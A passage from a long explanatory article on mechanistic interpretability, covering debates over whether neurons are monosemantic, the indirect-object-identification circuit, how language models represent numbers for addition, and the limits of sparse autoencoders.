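Leiphone links the 99% figure for modern designs to the improved visualizations, which suggests that "interpretable" means that a neuron's images look coherent to the person judging them. This is a weaker standard than whether a name predicts when the neuron fires. Cammarata's own correction shows the difference, because in 2020 a team of experienced researchers looked at images of whiskers and car fronts and were confident that the images shared no feature. He has put the retrained network online so that others can inspect its neurons, and he advises against relying on any single score for how clean a network is.

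Network size also matters. The last layer of the standard InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so categories have little need to share neurons in a well-trained network of that size. Smaller versions are a better test because their last layer has fewer neurons than there are categories. Each category accounts for about one training image in a thousand, and when features were that rare, every neuron in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues represented many of them. If each neuron in a much narrower last layer has one broad meaning, the toy networks are a poor guide to InceptionV1.

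A neuron for cars in general cannot distinguish a taxi from a sports car, so a small network that tells them apart must use several neurons. This could be ordinary composition, for example if one neuron detects cars and another detects yellow, and both would keep their names. It would be superposition if the network could recover "taxi" only from a combination of neurons unrelated to taxis. The small networks' accuracy on similar categories, and the neurons they use to separate them, would therefore be better evidence about packing than the share of neurons that look coherent.

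Leiphone describes how Cammarata also tested a severe shortage of neurons by reducing an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to ten and retraining the network from scratch. Layer 3b has no bypass, so all information had to go through those ten neurons. He found all ten interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors for different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a more detailed set.

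This result is evidence against the idea that a network short of neurons will always make unrelated features share them. It is weaker evidence against superposition, which depends on rare features. Curves are common, and InceptionV1 applies its curve detectors at hundreds of positions in every photograph. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stopped sharing neurons when features were common, and they merged correlated features when they had too few neurons. One would expect a merged curve detector under either account. Repeating the experiment in a late layer, where features are rarer, would better distinguish the two accounts.

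The architectural explanation is also partly compatible with superposition. If neurons in the late layers took on several meanings because those layers had too many features to represent, the layers were short of neurons, which is the condition under which superposition is supposed to occur. A better architecture could have fixed this by relieving the shortage. To rule out superposition, Cammarata needs to show that the meanings in the messy layers were related all along, which he does claim.

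### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining neurons that seem to have several meanings to recursive generalization, in which a neuron's response extends to adjacent meanings. Each new response can then extend in the same way.

The language-model neuron that grew from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" expanded first by spelling and then by meaning, so "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither. Leiphone illustrates the same process with an image neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers, which might extend to other yellow things, to round things and to animals in flower fields, and eventually to dogs and broccoli.

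The idea dates from *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), which Cammarata co-wrote before he had watched neurons grow during training. He has since watched them and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in copies of InceptionV1 with the original architecture, whose deep layers are still messy. He followed the least legible neurons he could find there and saw that they had grown into adjacent territory.

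If training packs meanings into neurons arbitrarily, a neuron's new meaning should have no particular connection to what it detected just before. A network trained from different random weights should also group different things, because many other groupings would have worked about as well. If new meanings instead grow out of earlier ones, a researcher who sees only an earlier saved copy of the network should be able to predict a neuron's next meaning better than chance.

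The prediction has to come first, because people can connect almost anything in a few steps. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts and each is close to 30 others. A randomly chosen concept then has a 3% chance of being close to a given one, but three steps with 30 choices each make 27,000 paths, enough to reach most of the 1,000 concepts. A plausible chain from flowers to broccoli is therefore weak evidence if it is found afterwards. Much stronger evidence would be a test of 100 neurons with one meaning each, in which the next meaning was close to the existing one in 60 cases, when chance would give about three. A neuron with several meanings is close to more concepts, so the comparison should use meanings taken at random from other neurons in the same layer.

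Even a successful prediction would not rule out every form of superposition. Prieto and colleagues' networks packed related words together because the overlap was useful. A neuron's history also doesn't show how later layers use it. If they treat "diy" and "do it yourself" alike, the neuron computes one broad variable. If they treat flowers and dogs differently, they need input from other neurons to distinguish them, as they would under superposition. Growth would then explain why those particular features ended up in the same neuron, but they would still need to be separated. The outgoing connections can distinguish these cases, so searching the car circuit for later neurons that read the dog neurons matters more than renaming the dog neurons.

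### The critics

The essay attracted praise and scepticism within days. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three objections, none of which is about the V shape or the dog neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and he thinks the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, finds the research interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

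"Hunch" is too dismissive a word for the work on image networks, where Cammarata retrained models and made claims that others can check. It fits better when applied to the generalization from these networks to all neural networks, which he presents as a hypothesis. The other half of Potts's objection is harder to answer, because a list of named neurons does not explain how a network combines them.

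Hilton's percentage is compatible with Cammarata's 99–100% because they measure different things. Hilton's is an estimate of how much researchers understand about the largest models, while Cammarata's is the share of readable neurons in the last layer of a fairly small image classifier. Someone could name every neuron in a layer and still not be able to explain most of the network's decisions. Nanda's view is also consistent with the correction to the two famous examples. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) presents him as disputing that most neurons are readable, but his reported objection is about how much the work changes.

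Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He does not regard the work as a full solution, and he considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes replication by people outside Goodfire more valuable, though it is not evidence against his results.

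Researchers have since extended the argument to language models. Cammarata estimates that in these models about 90% of neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron, have one main job. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published the companion paper on 10 November. On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with measurements from 23 models. Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged, but a larger number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so even a researcher who had a name for every neuron would have far more to combine in the larger model.

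## Language models: circuits with known roles and unfamiliar variables

Researchers who trace a circuit in a language model often learn how a part affects other parts before they learn what it represents. Some parts have roles that make sense only inside the network, such as reducing another part's attention to a repeated name. Others compute a quantity that is simple to define, such as the last digit of a sum, but hard to guess from the texts in which they are active.

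### Attention heads with roles

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the best-known circuit of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The circuit completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 small assigned it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. One way to find the answer is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps.

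1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Some other heads supply the same information by a different route.
2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) fetch this information and use it to lower the attention that the next group pays to "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at the last word, attend to the remaining name and raise its score as the next token.

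Wang and colleagues found these roles by replacing the signal along one route at a time with the signal from a sentence about three unrelated people. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of the original gap between the scores of the two names. Knowing the circuit also helped them find inputs that caused errors. When they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", so that both names were duplicates, the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

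The heads' labels describe what they do to names in the text or to other heads, and most of these labels don't correspond to a concept in the text. The S-inhibition heads send one signal for which name occurred twice and another, which has a larger effect, for where that name first occurred. The second signal is a pointer, like a page number in an index. Sentences in which the pointer has the same value would have no topic in common.

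A head's role can also be a poor guide to what it does at other times. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the gap between the scores fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They named the eight most important of these "backup name movers", after what they do in the damaged network. In the intact network, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

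The circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found differences as large as 87% of the original gap. They did not work out what the MLP layers contribute, although the model failed the task without them. Researchers still use the circuit as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, with about 80% accuracy on the paper's prompts.

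### Numbers on a helix

Addition is a better case for studying variables, because three teams have described how language models do it and their descriptions look very different. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

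They found that nine quantities describe most of what the residual stream holds about a number a. One is a itself, and the others are the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. To test it in GPT-J, they ran the model on a different sum and replaced the activations for the first number with those the helix predicts for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix did less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5, so the representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix doesn't capture.

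The four periods are enough to single out an answer. For 36 + 59, suppose each period T adds cos(2π(95 − c)/T) to the score of every candidate answer c, with equal weight.

| Answer c | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
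| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The three short periods identify the last digit, and the period of 100 identifies the approximate size.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as the clock algorithm found in the small networks trained on modular addition. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, though they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities. The variables before and after that step are therefore better understood than the step itself.

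### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from the neurons and found no single algorithm for arithmetic. They mainly studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B, and got similar results for Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and a larger Llama model. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to keep most of the model's performance on each operation.

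Many of these neurons fire when the numbers fit a simple pattern. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Another fires because the first number is even. Each neuron raises the score of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but the contributions add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because the rules work together in no particular order.

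The researchers listed the types of pattern they had seen and had a program compare each neuron with them. The program assigned a pattern to a neuron if the two overlapped by more than 60%. It assigned at least one pattern to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons assigned to one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

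The 91% overstates how many neurons have an accurate name, because a 60% overlap can leave much of a neuron's activity unexplained. The patterns were also ones that people could recognise, which Nikankin and colleagues discuss as a limitation. When they inspected neurons that the program could not classify, they found no clear pattern.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million learned features and calculated which features influenced which others on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths.

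- The approximate path starts with a feature for adding something near 57. It feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92.
- The exact path starts with a feature for a number that ends in 9. It leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to one for a sum that ends in 5.

The final step combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" to give 95. The estimate is off by 3, but any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens, which is the method taught in school. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, so asking a model is an unreliable way to find out what its features mean.

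The researchers could name these features because they plotted each one's activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers. A perfect detector for "6 plus 9" would fire on 200 of those pairs, forming a regular grid. The same feature is much harder to recognise in ordinary text, where it fires in academic citations, tables of astronomical measurements and spreadsheets, often where there is no plus sign.

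One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960, so the model has to predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. In the astronomical table, an observation begins at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is likely to be 45.

Someone who saw only these examples might call the feature polysemantic, or name it after the citations that appear fairly often among them. "Adds 6 and 9" covers all the cases, but a reader can't see the addition in the citation without knowing when the journal began. The obstacle here is an unfamiliar variable. Features like this also affect the output in different ways. In a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the answer "9", but they also feed other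 features that lead it to output 27.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples because the method had worked on them. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so unfamiliar variables may be the easier part of the problem.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the difference between helices and heuristics comes from the two teams looking at different parts of the models. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the residual stream, while Nikankin and colleagues began with neurons, which take weighted sums of what is in that stream. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

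The simplest heuristic shows how one neuron can fit both descriptions. If a is the first number, the wave with period 2 is cos(πa), which is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd. A ReLU neuron that takes this wave as input fires exactly when a is even. Nikankin and colleagues would classify the neuron by that pattern, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as responding to one component of the helix. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with formulas made of such waves and straight lines, and kept about 75% of the performance.

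The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with this account. The approximate path has the same role as the line and the period of 100, and the exact path has the same role as the three short periods. However, Haiku is a different model, and the method for finding its features favours parts that are active on few inputs. A wave has some value for every number, so it would be hard to find this way even if the model used one.

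A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65, so a neuron that fires only for results between 150 and 180 needs some input besides the waves, perhaps from the line. Many neurons that are better described by a heuristic could account for the missing 25% of performance.

The teams also disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations don't resolve the disagreement, because a neuron that reads a wave would also be inactive on many problems, and removing it would also harm some sums more than others. Removing one wave from the residual stream would be a better test. In the table above, 95 scores 2.88 points higher than 94 and 96, but without the wave of period 2 it would lead by only 0.88. If the clock account is right, removing that wave should make every sum more likely to be off by one. If the model relies on a loose collection of rules,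 the damage should vary more from sum to sum.

### Features that need more than one direction

The helix is hard to describe with one name per direction. Its period-10 component places each number on a circle according to its last digit, and a position on that circle requires two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The cosine alone is the same for numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 7.

The days of the week behave similarly. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the activations for the seven days lie at the corners of a heptagon, and those for the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure. If the days are placed on a circle of radius 1 with the first axis pointing at Monday, then Monday is at 1 on that axis, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. The best name for this axis might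 be "closeness to Monday". But axes at any other angle would describe the circle just as well, so only the whole plane has a natural name, "day of the week".

Whether this is superposition depends on how one counts features. If each day is a feature, there are seven features in two dimensions, and they interfere. If position in the week is a single two-dimensional feature, there is no interference, and the overlap between Monday and Tuesday gives later layers the information that these days are neighbours.

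One way to choose between these descriptions is to test whether the points between the days on the circle mean anything. Mistral 7B, an open language model, placed "very early" on a given day towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as expected if it represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges this interpretation with 49,678 passages of web text that end in a weekday. The study replaced each passage's last word with each of the seven days in turn, to separate movement around the ring from a shift caused by the preceding text. If the same preceding text shifts all seven days in the same direction, a point between Monday and Tuesday need not represent a time between them.

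The distinction matters for naming, because a set of separate points is easy to cut into pieces and a continuous curve is not. Seven learned features, one for each day, would describe the heptagon exactly, and each would have a familiar name. But suppose that the activations can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1 and that a method describes each point with only one of k evenly spaced features. The largest error is then

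sin(π/k),

which is 0.31 for ten features, 0.10 for 32 and 0.03 for 100. A larger dictionary always reduces the error, so its size, rather than anything in the model, determines how many pieces the circle falls into.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines of text at a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line. Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, and each learned feature covers a stretch of the curve. One feature might be named "roughly 35 to 50 characters since the last line break". The name is accurate, but the cut-off points are arbitrary, and a dictionary of a different size could put them elsewhere. "Number of characters so far" would be a better name, but it describes all the features together rather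 than any one of them.

Naming the shape of the curve is also difficult. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a language model's character counts. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Fine-tuning the model to follow an ideal helix raised the 69% to 93%, and the model then misplaced line breaks by an average of 7.3 characters. Fine-tuning it directly on the task reduced the error to 4.6 characters, though the helix still explained only 73% of the variance. The model that fit the helix more closely was worse at placing line breaks, which is a reason to be careful about treating the ideal helix as the variable the model uses.

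In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) question whether features should be described as directions at all. In a network of ReLU neurons, each neuron divides the space of inputs into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, these divisions cut the space into many small regions, called polytopes, and inside each one the network only multiplies by constants and adds. Black and colleagues proposed that groups of neighbouring regions have single meanings even where directions do not. This description handles curves easily. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and someone would still have to find the groups and name them.

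### Three neurons for "social security"

The arithmetic and counting examples mostly illustrate unfamiliar variables and features that don't fit a single direction. The best direct evidence of shared neurons in language models comes from ordinary phrases. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes to test whether each feature could be detected from at most k neurons.

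Gurnee and colleagues' main example of superposition is "social security", which means something different from its two words separately. Three neurons in one early layer respond to the phrase, but each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so they rarely produce a high total. They found similar neurons for all 21 compound words they tested.

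Phrases are well suited to this arrangement. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron. But only one pair can end at any token, so two different phrases of the same length are never active together, which removes the main source of interference. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, the combination they had predicted for neurons that detect many phrases in superposition.

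Anyone who tried to name these neurons from their strongest activations would have been misled. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but in a search of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to detect only a context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Switching off the French neuron in the smallest model raised the model's loss on French by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. The researchers doubt that anyone could prove such a neuron has just one meaning, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

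Other neurons had one plausible meaning that didn't match a standard category. A neuron in the largest model fired on most verbs, but not on passive verbs or on past participles in certain grammatical roles. Another seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, and scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but more than half of its activations were on other text, mostly section titles. The researchers had tested too narrow a name for this neuron, and "title" would have been the right one.

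Probes have trouble telling superposition from ordinary composition, such as a network detecting a taxi from neurons for cars and for yellow. A probe for living female footballers might need three neurons, as the probe for "social security" does, even if each neuron had a clear name. The compound words are more convincing evidence of superposition because their individual neurons respond to many unrelated things. Still, a probe can only show that the information is present. Cammarata's objection to the car circuit applies here too: someone has to show that a later part of the model adds up the three "social security" neurons and uses the result.

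### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, asked how many neurons a task needs. They studied Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". If each relevant feature were spread over thousands of neurons, a circuit made of neurons would have to be very large.

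About 200 neurons were enough for the model to prefer the right verb form about as strongly as before, with every other neuron fixed at its average. When those 200 were fixed instead, the model lost nearly all of its preference. Circuits of learned features from sparse autoencoders were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they measured the MLP layer's output after it had been mixed back into the residual stream. Measuring the neurons themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference in size.

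The researchers also traced how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer, usually in the way the group's name suggests. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state.

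The group names fit the circuit better than the individual neurons. One neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly responds to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". The most influential "say a capital" neuron has the automatic description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", which concerns its input. Its effect on the output is clearer, since changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about different cities.

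These results are good evidence against features that are spread over whole layers, but weaker evidence against superposition. A small circuit shows that a task needs few neurons, but gives little information about how many other tasks those neurons serve. For example, a circuit that detected "social security" with Gurnee and colleagues' three neurons would be very sparse, even though each neuron is polysemantic. To find out whether the 200 neurons for verb agreement also serve other tasks, one would have to test what else depends on them.

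The two teams also studied different models and tasks. Gurnee and colleagues found most of their evidence for shared neurons in the early layers of fairly small models, where the task is to recognise an enormous number of phrases. Arora and colleagues studied a larger and newer model on tasks involving grammar and a few well-known facts. They suspect that the model's neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, may allow a layer to hold more features while remaining sparse. Both results could therefore hold within one model, with heavily shared neurons in the first layers and more specialised ones later.

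Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete sparse circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and it has far more connections than neurons. On the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb form.

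## Replacing neurons with learned features

If features share neurons but each has its own direction, rewriting a layer's activations using a larger set of directions should give parts that people can name. Since 2023, researchers have tested this prediction of superposition with sparse autoencoders. The learned features are often easier to name than neurons, but networks with random weights also yield features with plausible names, and the method creates new naming problems.

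### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations x into strengths for the items of a dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from those strengths. Bricken and colleagues used the form

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), and then x′ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The encoder reads item i along the direction eᵢ, and the decoder writes it along the direction dᵢ, which has length 1. The b and cᵢ are constants. The network under study stays fixed while training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

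L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the items, so that few are active on any input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

A dictionary of three features would separate chess, snow and tax, which share two neurons in the triangle example. Each feature would have a one-word name, which neither neuron had. For a text about tax, the encoder gives the features strengths of 0, 0 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds the neurons' activations of −½ and −0.87 exactly.

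Only the sparsity term selects the directions, because a dictionary with as many items as there are ReLU neurons could copy each neuron and have no reconstruction error. The penalty also reduces an item's strength from its correct value a to a − λ/2, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf. Many later designs, known as TopK, avoid this by keeping only the k strongest items on each input.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. It can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, so researchers can calculate direct connections between its features and those of other layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind used to trace the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuits, a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones.

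Bricken and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They used eight billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items, and studied one with 4,096 items most closely. They chose a method about as powerful as an MLP layer because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network cannot access. They argued that the typical item was interpretable, and that several items, including one that responded to Hebrew text, had specific effects on the output and matched no single neuron. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

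### Larger dictionaries

In Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries, features often split. An item for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three items, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found separate items for tokens that start with "L" and with "l" in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. They do not regard this as a problem, because both items have clear names. They count a split when adding an item noticeably improves detection of a concept. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, uses the same test, with a threshold of 0.03 on a score from 0 to 1.

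A larger dictionary also contains features that a smaller one misses altogether. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An item carried new information if it reduced the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, and duplicated something already represented there if it increased the error. Of the 1,536 items in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-item dictionary. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary pointed in quite different directions.

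As a dictionary grows, the sparsity term eventually favours compounds, so a large dictionary doesn't necessarily contain every feature. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six items, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

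Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a blue square activates both at strength 1. Separate items for blue and square have a total strength of 2. A single item pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the compound item even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

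To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 item directions of a large dictionary. It described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 items. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of an item's parts picked the right item from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

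This is good evidence that the items of a large dictionary can be broken down further, but weaker evidence about the network itself. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Prieto and colleagues' small networks also gave related words overlapping directions because the overlap was useful. A network could place Einstein near other scientists for the same reason while still representing him as a single feature. To settle this, one would have to test whether later layers use "Einstein" as a whole or only its parts.

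### Features that fail to fire

Training to reduce the total strength of active items also causes a less visible problem when one feature implies another. For example, "short" starts with S, so separate items for "short" and "starts with S" would both fire on that word. Training can reduce the total strength by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" item and stopping the general item from firing on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

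"A is for Absorption" demonstrated this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and feature 1 in 5%. When the features were independent, a dictionary of four items recovered them all. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the item for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the item for feature 1 represented both. If each feature has strength 1, separate items have an average total strength of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, feature 0's item fires in only 20% of inputs, and in the other 5% a single item fires with strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The average is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, and the reconstruction is equally good.

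This example has no superposition, since there are 50 dimensions for only four features. Absorption is therefore a fault of the method and not evidence about how much superposition the network has.

In Gemma 2 2B, one learned feature looked like a good detector for tokens that start with S, scoring 0.81 out of 1. It failed to fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Another feature, which detected "short", pointed only slightly along the direction for an initial S but fired about five times as strongly as the general feature did elsewhere. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. This effect mostly disappeared once Chanin and colleagues had taken out the part of the feature's direction that represented an initial S.

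Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve it. Because of absorption, the accurate name for the "starts with S" item is "starts with S, except in words that have an item of their own". The item's strongest examples all support the shorter name, which correctly names something the model represents. Finding the exceptions requires a search for cases where the item should fire and doesn't.

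### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If a layer had one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched items one to one between two autoencoders and counted an item as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 42% of 32,768 items were shared in one layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,072 in a layer of Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the items from one run had appeared in no other.

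Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. So even a feature with a clear name may not appear in another run. The overlap between runs was larger for autoencoders with the penalty on total strength than for TopK ones, and it fell as dictionaries grew.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features fired less often, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones roughly offset this difference in firing, but still damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

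The unstable directions nevertheless lay in much the same subspace in every run. Each autoencoder divided that subspace differently, just as different axes can describe the same plane. This fits features that need several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. These directions lack names because they depend on the choice of basis, and training a larger dictionary will not solve that.

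### Plausible features from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used a language model to describe a sample of the learned features, then measured how well the descriptions predicted when those features fired. The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially for the larger models. The difference was greater in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer.

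The names from random networks can be accurate. A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and some of this structure survives in later layers. An item that fires on the word "lion" can therefore be named accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about lions. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores dropped almost to chance.

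In trained networks, the autoencoder's items responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they continued to respond to only one or a few. Superposition is supposed to explain features that a network learned because they were useful. Items for single words are therefore weak evidence for superposition, since the autoencoder also finds them in random networks, and the more abstract items are better evidence.

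Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. They either froze the encoder or the decoder directions at their random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from those values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

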